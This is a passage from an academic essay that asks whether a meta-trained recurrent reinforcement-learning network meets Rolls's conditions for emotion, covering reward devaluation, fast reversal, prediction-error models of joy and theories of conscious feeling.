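| Always 1 | None | Press |
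| Always 1 | New input, added after training | Unpredictable |
| 1 or 0, depending on the episode | None | Press, then stop if the juice brings a reward of 0 |
| 1 or 0, depending on the episode | Input present throughout training | Wait |

Only the network in the last row would pass the devaluation test. The network in the third row adapts by sampling the juice, which the test prevents. Even sampling would fail if the network received the taste of juice instead of a number, which Wang and Kurth-Nelson consider possible. Juice still tastes like juice to a sated animal, so the input would still indicate success.

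Passing the test would not prove that the network plans, because "wait when sated" could be a fixed response. A better test would use two foods and sometimes swap which lever delivers which food. Researchers could leave one combination out of training, such as satiety for pellets while the left lever delivers pellets, and see whether the network chooses correctly the first time that combination occurs.

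The comparison with animals is also uneven. A rat has experienced hunger and satiety throughout its life before the experiment, and in Rolls's theory its genes make hunger raise the value of food but not of water. A network with no comparable signal lacks something the rat did not have to learn by pressing the lever.

### Experiments with related models

Nobody seems to have run a devaluation experiment on a network like Wang and Kurth-Nelson's. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, with a simulated robot that uses a recurrent network. The robot forms a habitual intention from its surroundings alone, and a goal-directed one by searching for an intention whose predicted result matches an image of the goal. It then averages the two, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ measures that intention's uncertainty.

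Suppose the habit favours left (−1) with a σ of 1, and the goal favours right (+1) with a σ of 0.5. Their weights are 1 and 4, so the weighted average is 0.6 and the robot goes right. If practice reduces the habit's σ to 0.25, its weight rises to 16, the average becomes −0.6, and the robot goes left despite the goal. When Han and colleagues simulated devaluation by changing the goal, longer training did make behaviour more habitual. But they had given the robot a separate goal and a way to search for it, so the experiment does not show that reward training alone would produce sensitivity to a goal's worth.

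Okitsu and Sakai's model, which is not a recurrent network, shows that frozen weights do not in themselves prevent goal-directed behaviour. The model predicts outcomes a few steps ahead, multiplies each by its current worth and adds a learned estimate of what comes later. After training, Okitsu and Sakai stopped all learning and changed the worth of the food from 1 to −1. The model immediately pressed less, though the effect shrank as training sessions increased towards 40. It could respond at once because it stores the worth of an outcome separately from the predictions that lead to it, whereas nothing in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's training required their network to do so.

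## Whether such networks meet Rolls's conditions for emotion

The network Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained would probably keep choosing an option after its reward had lost its value. Whether that rules out emotion in Rolls's sense depends on whether he requires emotional systems to adjust to such changes or only describes them as doing so.

### Where flexibility enters the theory

Rolls connects emotion with several kinds of flexibility. An animal can find a new action that leads to an old goal, stop pursuing a goal that has lost its value, or revise its view of which stimulus leads to the goal. One-trial reversal is the fastest form of the last of these.

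Rolls (2014), in *Emotion and decision-making explained*, a summary of his book of that name, argues that emotions evolved because they allow freedom of action. In his account, specifying goals in the genes works better than specifying responses, because fixed responses take more genetic information to specify, leave more room for error and adapt poorly when the environment changes. Fixed responses can be useful for a few stimuli, as in Rolls's example of chickens pecking at small grains by instinct, but an animal whose genes make sweet tastes rewarding can learn almost any action that produces them.

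This freedom also separates rewards from simpler attractions. A plant bends towards light, and a single-celled organism such as *Euglena* swims towards it, but neither can learn another way to reach it. Rolls therefore does not count the light as a reward. To test whether food is a reward for a rat, he suggests checking whether the rat can be trained either to raise or to lower its tail for food. If it can learn both, the food is not tied to a fixed movement.

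Since 2025, Rolls's definition has covered only behaviour "under the control of the reward or punisher, the goal value", so it requires giving up a goal that has lost its value. Rolls had already written in 2014 that goals must direct behaviour independently of habits, but his definition at the time did not mention this.

Rolls cites fast reversal as evidence that the emotional system of primates uses a model, and in 2014 he suggested that such reversal may depend on the granular orbitofrontal cortex, which rodents lack. He had already linked the amygdala in 1990 with forming associations between stimuli and reinforcers, and the orbitofrontal cortex with correcting responses when those associations no longer hold. On that view, an animal can have an emotional response before it needs to reverse it.

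Rolls treats fast reversal as a mark of the primate emotional system. The idea that a system must reverse in one trial to have emotions is a reconstruction of his view, though an understandable one given how closely he connects fast reversal and emotion.

### Why fast reversal is neither necessary nor sufficient

Rolls says rodents lack one-trial reversal, so they would have no emotions if it were necessary for emotion. But he defines rewards and punishers for animals in general, and his test for a reward uses a rat.

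A defender of the requirement could accept this result. Rolls does regard much research on rodent fear as a poor guide to human emotion. But his objection is that freezing and changes in heart rate can follow a tone directly, without an emotional state in between, not that rodents reverse too slowly.

The requirement also gives odd results within a single species. The macaques in the 1996 experiment took an average of 14 trials to reverse with shapes and 75 with odours, so even a looser limit of 20 trials would mean that a monkey could have emotions about the sight of food but not its smell. Pain is a clearer counterexample. Rolls points out that an animal escapes from the first painful stimulus of its life without having learned that pain is bad. If pain can produce an emotion before any learning, emotion cannot depend on the ability to reverse what one has learned.

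Fast reversal is not sufficient for emotion either. Deco and Rolls's hand-built circuit reverses after one failure, and its licking does not depend on a need for juice. A much simpler program can also reverse after one failure by storing one bit that indicates which of two options is rewarded, choosing that option, and flipping the bit after a failure. When rewards are certain, this program always switches after a single failure, more reliably than Sang's macaques. Rolls would hardly count the flip of a bit as frustration, because he requires emotional states to have functions such as helping an animal learn new actions.

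### The trained network, condition by condition

Rolls framed his conditions for animals, so applying them to a network extends their scope. The table applies them to the main version of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network after training, with its weights frozen.

| Condition | Place in Rolls's theory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A reinforcer produces a state | Core of the definition | Met |
| An omitted reward has a distinct effect | Separates frustration and sadness from other emotions | Met in part |
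| A state comes between stimulus and action | Separates emotions from reflexes and habits | Met in part |
| The goal controls behaviour | Explicit part of the definition since 2025 | Not met |
| There are many kinds of primary reward | Explains the range of emotions | Not met |

Rolls requires an emotion to be a state produced by a reinforcer. His formal definition of a reinforcer requires a change in how likely an action is to recur, but not a change in synapses. The reward input can therefore qualify while the weights stay fixed, as in the earlier example with a single memory unit, where one reward for choosing left made the network much more likely to choose left again.

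The input would have this effect even if it no longer matched the real payoffs. If experimenters sent a trained bandit network a 1 after every left choice and a 0 after every right one, it would settle on the left arm however poor that arm was. Rolls gives a similar explanation of drug addiction, in which cocaine and amphetamine act where signals of reward value reach the systems that control approach, and those systems respond as they would to real rewards.

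The effect of a particular reward depends on training. In the task with eleven arms, a reward of 0.2 from the last arm led the network to choose the second arm next, so the reward worked as a clue rather than a reinforcer. This is not a serious objection to the networks meeting Rolls's conditions, because animals also leave an option that has just rewarded them. The rats in the maze with depleting food often left a patch straight after a reward, and the food was still a reward for them.

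In the two-target task, the network received a reward of 0 both when it expected nothing and when it expected a reward. Its activity moved into the other cluster only when it had expected a reward, so the network responds to an omitted reward differently from an ordinary absence of reward.

According to Rolls, the neurons in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex that respond to a missing reward do not respond to a stimulus that predicts salty water, while other neurons there do respond to expected punishers. A network can distinguish a missing reward from a punisher only if it receives different inputs for the two. It did in the simulation of Harlow's task, where a wrong choice lost a point, but most of the bandit tasks had no punisher.

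The version of the network that received prediction errors instead of rewards has a bigger problem. If a reward is worth 1 and a punisher −1, four situations that Rolls associates with different emotions produce only two different prediction errors.

| Event | Expected | Received | Prediction error | Emotion in Rolls's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected reward | 0 | 1 | +1 | Happiness |
| Omitted punisher | −1 | 0 | +1 | Relief |
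| Omitted reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | Frustration, anger or sadness |
| Unexpected punisher | 0 | −1 | −1 | Fear |

To tell relief from happiness, this network would need to keep a separate record of what it had expected.

Frustration can also change how hard an animal tries. Rolls writes that an animal can work harder when a reward is missing if further attempts might recover it, and that the action can weaken if nothing will. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network chooses between actions but cannot perform one with more effort. In the bandit tasks it always has another arm to try, so there is no distinction between anger, when something can be done, and sadness, when nothing can.

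**A state between stimulus and action.** Rolls expects the representation of value to last while an animal seeks a goal or after it has missed one, so that it can guide the animal's next action. The network's activity lasts from one trial to the next and guides the next choice. But an emotional state should also leave the choice of action open, as when fear leads an animal to try another way out because its usual escape route is blocked.

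The simulation of Harlow's task comes closest to meeting this condition. The rewarded photograph could appear on either side, so the same stored information led the network to turn left on one trial and right on another. However, turning towards a picture is a simple approach response, not the arbitrary action Rolls requires.

A version of the rat test could settle the question. Researchers would train a network to choose photographs in some problems by looking at them and in others by pressing a button below them. In the test, the network would first choose between two new photographs by looking, and learn which one was rewarded. It would then have to choose between the same two by pressing. If it pressed the correct button on the first attempt, its activity must have stored something about the photograph rather than a tendency to look at it. Wang and Kurth-Nelson report no such test.

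**Control by the goal** is the condition that counts most heavily against the network, because it is part of Rolls's definition. The network receives no satiety signal and does not need to store a reward's value separately from the choices that bring it (see the previous section). Training with a satiety signal could change this, but until someone shows that it does, the network lacks emotions by the 2025 definition, however fast it reverses.

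**Many kinds of primary reward.** Rolls holds that each of the hundred or so unlearned reinforcers needs its own controls, so that hunger raises the value of food but not of water. The values share a common scale, which lets different rewards compete for control of behaviour. But Rolls denies that the brain converts them into a common currency, because that would not identify which reward to pursue. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network receives reward in this form, as a single number.

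Suppose one lever brings food worth 0.8 to a hungry animal and another brings water worth 0.3. After a meal, the food is worth only 0.2. An animal that knows what each lever brings can go straight to the water, but a network that stores only the levers' earlier values has to try the food lever again to detect the change.

Rolls's definition of emotion does not require more than one primary reward. A creature with a single reward could be pleased to get it and frustrated to miss it, though its range of emotions would be narrow.

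### Joy as a prediction error

Some computer scientists start from the signals in a learning algorithm and ask which of them resemble emotions. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens describes his group's proposals to model joy and distress as positive and negative prediction errors, and hope and fear as predictions of future errors. Their simulated agents learned to walk along a slippery cliff, and hope and fear were most convincing when the agents used a model of the task to predict those errors. A simpler option is to treat the learned value of a situation as hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative.

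Broekens gives several reasons to connect joy with prediction error. Dopamine is associated with both prediction errors and euphoria. People also respond less to a joke each time they hear it, much as a prediction error shrinks when the same outcome recurs. He asks whether joy might be the error signal itself, but treats this as a hypothesis to test.

Rolls's own arithmetic gives a different answer. In his example, there is a 50% chance of receiving fruit juice worth 1. The motivational state before the outcome has a value of 0.5. The emotional state afterwards has a value of 1 if the juice comes and 0 if it does not. The table extends this example to other probabilities and adds the prediction error.

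| Chance of juice | Outcome | Value of emotional state (Rolls) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No juice | 0 | −0.1 |
| 50% | Juice | 1 | +0.5 |
| 50% | No juice | 0 | −0.5 |
| 90% | No juice | 0 | −0.9 |
| 100% | Juice | 1 | 0 |

The last row supports Rolls, because people can enjoy a drink they fully expected. The pleasure of a food also fades during a meal, but this effect is largely specific to that food, and a different one can still taste good. Becoming used to an outcome would not explain this difference if the diner expected both foods equally.

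The rows without juice favour Broekens. Not getting juice that was 90% likely should be more frustrating than not getting juice that was 10% likely, but Rolls's figure is 0 for both. His theory can explain the difference only if the emotional state also reflects an error, such as the one his non-reward neurons signal. A combined account seems most plausible, in which pleasure depends mainly on the reward and frustration on the difference between the reward and what the animal expected.

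It is also awkward to identify emotion with the prediction error in the trained network. In the main version, once the weights are frozen, neither the error nor the value estimate affects anything the network does. If joy were this error, it would have no effect in that version, but it would directly influence the next choice in the version that receives the error as an input. Two networks that behave very similarly would therefore differ in whether joy affected their behavior.

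Broekens can accept an emotion that does not affect a robot's behaviour, because he thinks that displaying learning signals as emotions would still make the robot easier for people to understand. Rolls would not count a state without a function as an emotion.

Broekens notes that researchers can easily attach emotional labels to signals. For example, psychologists think that a person's sense of control over a situation affects their emotions. A modeller could represent control as the difference in value between the present situation and the next one, or between the best and worst possible next situations. Broekens finds both equally plausible.

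He therefore wants researchers to agree on standard tests based on human and animal emotion. For example, a model's fear should fade after repeated safe experience. Its signals should also appear in the order seen in infants, who show distress from their first months but fear only at seven or eight months. This second test is easy to pass because, in many learning algorithms, value estimates start near zero and change only after errors, so the counterpart of distress comes before the counterpart of fear. A simple gradual learner passes it as easily as a recurrent network does.

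### Emotion as the organisation of behaviour

In *Emotions*, Arbib and Fellous look for an account that could apply to both animals and robots, regardless of what they are made of or how they came about. They separate the outward expression of emotion, which helps individuals communicate, from its role in organising behaviour. A robot with a reliable power supply has little use for hunger, and it doesn't need to reproduce because factories build new robots. Its tasks determine which emotions, if any, would be useful to it. On this account, the network's lack of biological rewards matters much less than it does for Rolls.

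Arbib and Fellous suggest that a robot could group its many strategies into a few modes, choose a mode quickly and then choose a strategy within it. A fleeing cat, for example, must still decide whether to take its mouse and whether to climb a tree. They compare motivation to a bias towards one group of strategies, and emotion to the way such biases interact with more careful evaluation. Emotion causes trouble when a quick commitment overrides caution, or when worry prevents a quick response that is needed.

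The jump between clusters in the two-target task looks a little like a change of mode, but the network has almost nothing to decide within each mode. The network that adjusts to volatility is a better candidate, because its activity sets how much each new result counts, which affects many later choices. Arbib and Fellous connect emotion in the brain with chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, which can change how large numbers of neurons respond. They also mention a suggestion that these chemicals could be a key to meta-learning. But the network has no quick commitment that a slower process checks, so it lacks the interaction that Arbib and Fellous compare to emotion.

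Theories also disagree about whether automatic behaviour involves emotion. Arbib and Fellous describe a scheme by Andrew Ortony and colleagues in which well-learned, automatic activity can involve primitive, unconscious emotions, while full emotions require self-reflection. Rolls thinks that emotion mostly disappears once behaviour becomes automatic. If the network's fast switch is an elaborate habit, it could involve a primitive emotion on Ortony's account and none on Rolls's. A devaluation test would show whether the switch is a habit, but not which definition of emotion is better.

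### Objections to defining emotion by reinforcers

A small change would make the one-bit program described earlier look more emotional. Suppose a programmer adds a second bit that indicates hunger, and the program waits whenever that bit is off. The program now responds to rewards and their omission, carries a state from trial to trial, and stops when its goal loses value. More bits could represent thirst and other needs. If this program meets Rolls's conditions for emotion, the conditions are too broad.

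Rolls can best defend his theory by appealing to emotion's role in learning. The program cannot learn that a new stimulus predicts food or discover a new action that obtains food. The frozen recurrent network can do more. It learned which of two unfamiliar photographs was rewarded and found the better arm by trial and error, but it cannot learn an action outside its fixed set. Rolls does not specify how much learning an emotional system needs, so it makes more sense to treat emotion of this kind as a matter of degree.

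Another complaint is that Rolls's list of rewards is arbitrary. *Reward and punishment*, a review of his work in Times Higher Education, objects that people who enjoy Cabernet find its tannin rewarding, which does not fit his classification neatly. The reviewer does not consider this fatal, and compares present schemes for classifying emotions to attempts to classify the chemical elements before Mendeleev's periodic table.

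Rolls can reply to this, because he accepts that learning can change the values that genes set, as when people come to dislike a food that made them ill. He also allows that some of the primary reinforcers he lists may be learned. But if learning can explain any exception, it is hard to say what evidence would show that a particular reward is not innate. This difficulty does not arise for the network, because its designers decide what counts as a reward.

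Other critics think a definition based on reinforcers leaves out the body. William James and Carl Lange argued in the nineteenth century that emotional feelings come from sensing bodily changes such as a racing heart. On their view, a network without a body could not have emotional feelings, whatever it learned. Rolls objects that this theory does not explain why some events set off the bodily changes and others do not. Changes in heart rate, breathing and hormones can distinguish fear from anger, but few finer shades of emotion. When people imagine an emotional event, their bodies respond less, although the emotion can still be strong. Emotional responses also persist when surgery in dogs or spinal injuries in people interrupt signals from the body. If Rolls is right, the network's lack of a body does not by itself rule out emotion.

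Emotions that serve no purpose are a problem for any account of emotion based on function. Arbib and Fellous mention the anger of a driver stuck in traffic, which has no apparent use. Rolls can say that anger usually helps an animal recover a lost reward, even if it does not help this driver. The same reply would apply to a network whose fast switching sometimes lowered its score, as long as the switching usually helped.

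### Conscious feeling

None of these conditions concerns whether a network feels anything. Rolls describes several brain routes from a stimulus to behaviour, ranging from reflexes and habits to goal-directed actions and reasoning. He thinks the emotional states behind goal-directed actions may not be conscious.

Rolls links conscious feeling to reasoning instead. When a plan with several steps fails, the person who made it has to work out which step was wrong. Rolls proposes that this requires thinking about one's own earlier thoughts, and that such thinking feels like something. He calls this only a hypothesis and warns against drawing practical conclusions from it.

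Training a recurrent network also involves working out which earlier steps led to a good or bad result, but backpropagation does this from outside the network. No part of the network examines its own plans, so even a network that passed every test described here would lack what Rolls connects with feeling. Arbib and Fellous leave aside whether a robot has feelings because they know of no criterion for deciding.

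Amygdala damage in people, as mentioned earlier, changes emotional experience very little, although it alters bodily responses similar to those studied in rats. Neuroscientists had found that rats need the amygdala to freeze at a tone that predicts a shock, and concluded that it produces fear as people experience it. Rolls concludes that researchers should not infer feelings from such responses, and a network's fast switch after a missing reward is no better evidence of feeling.
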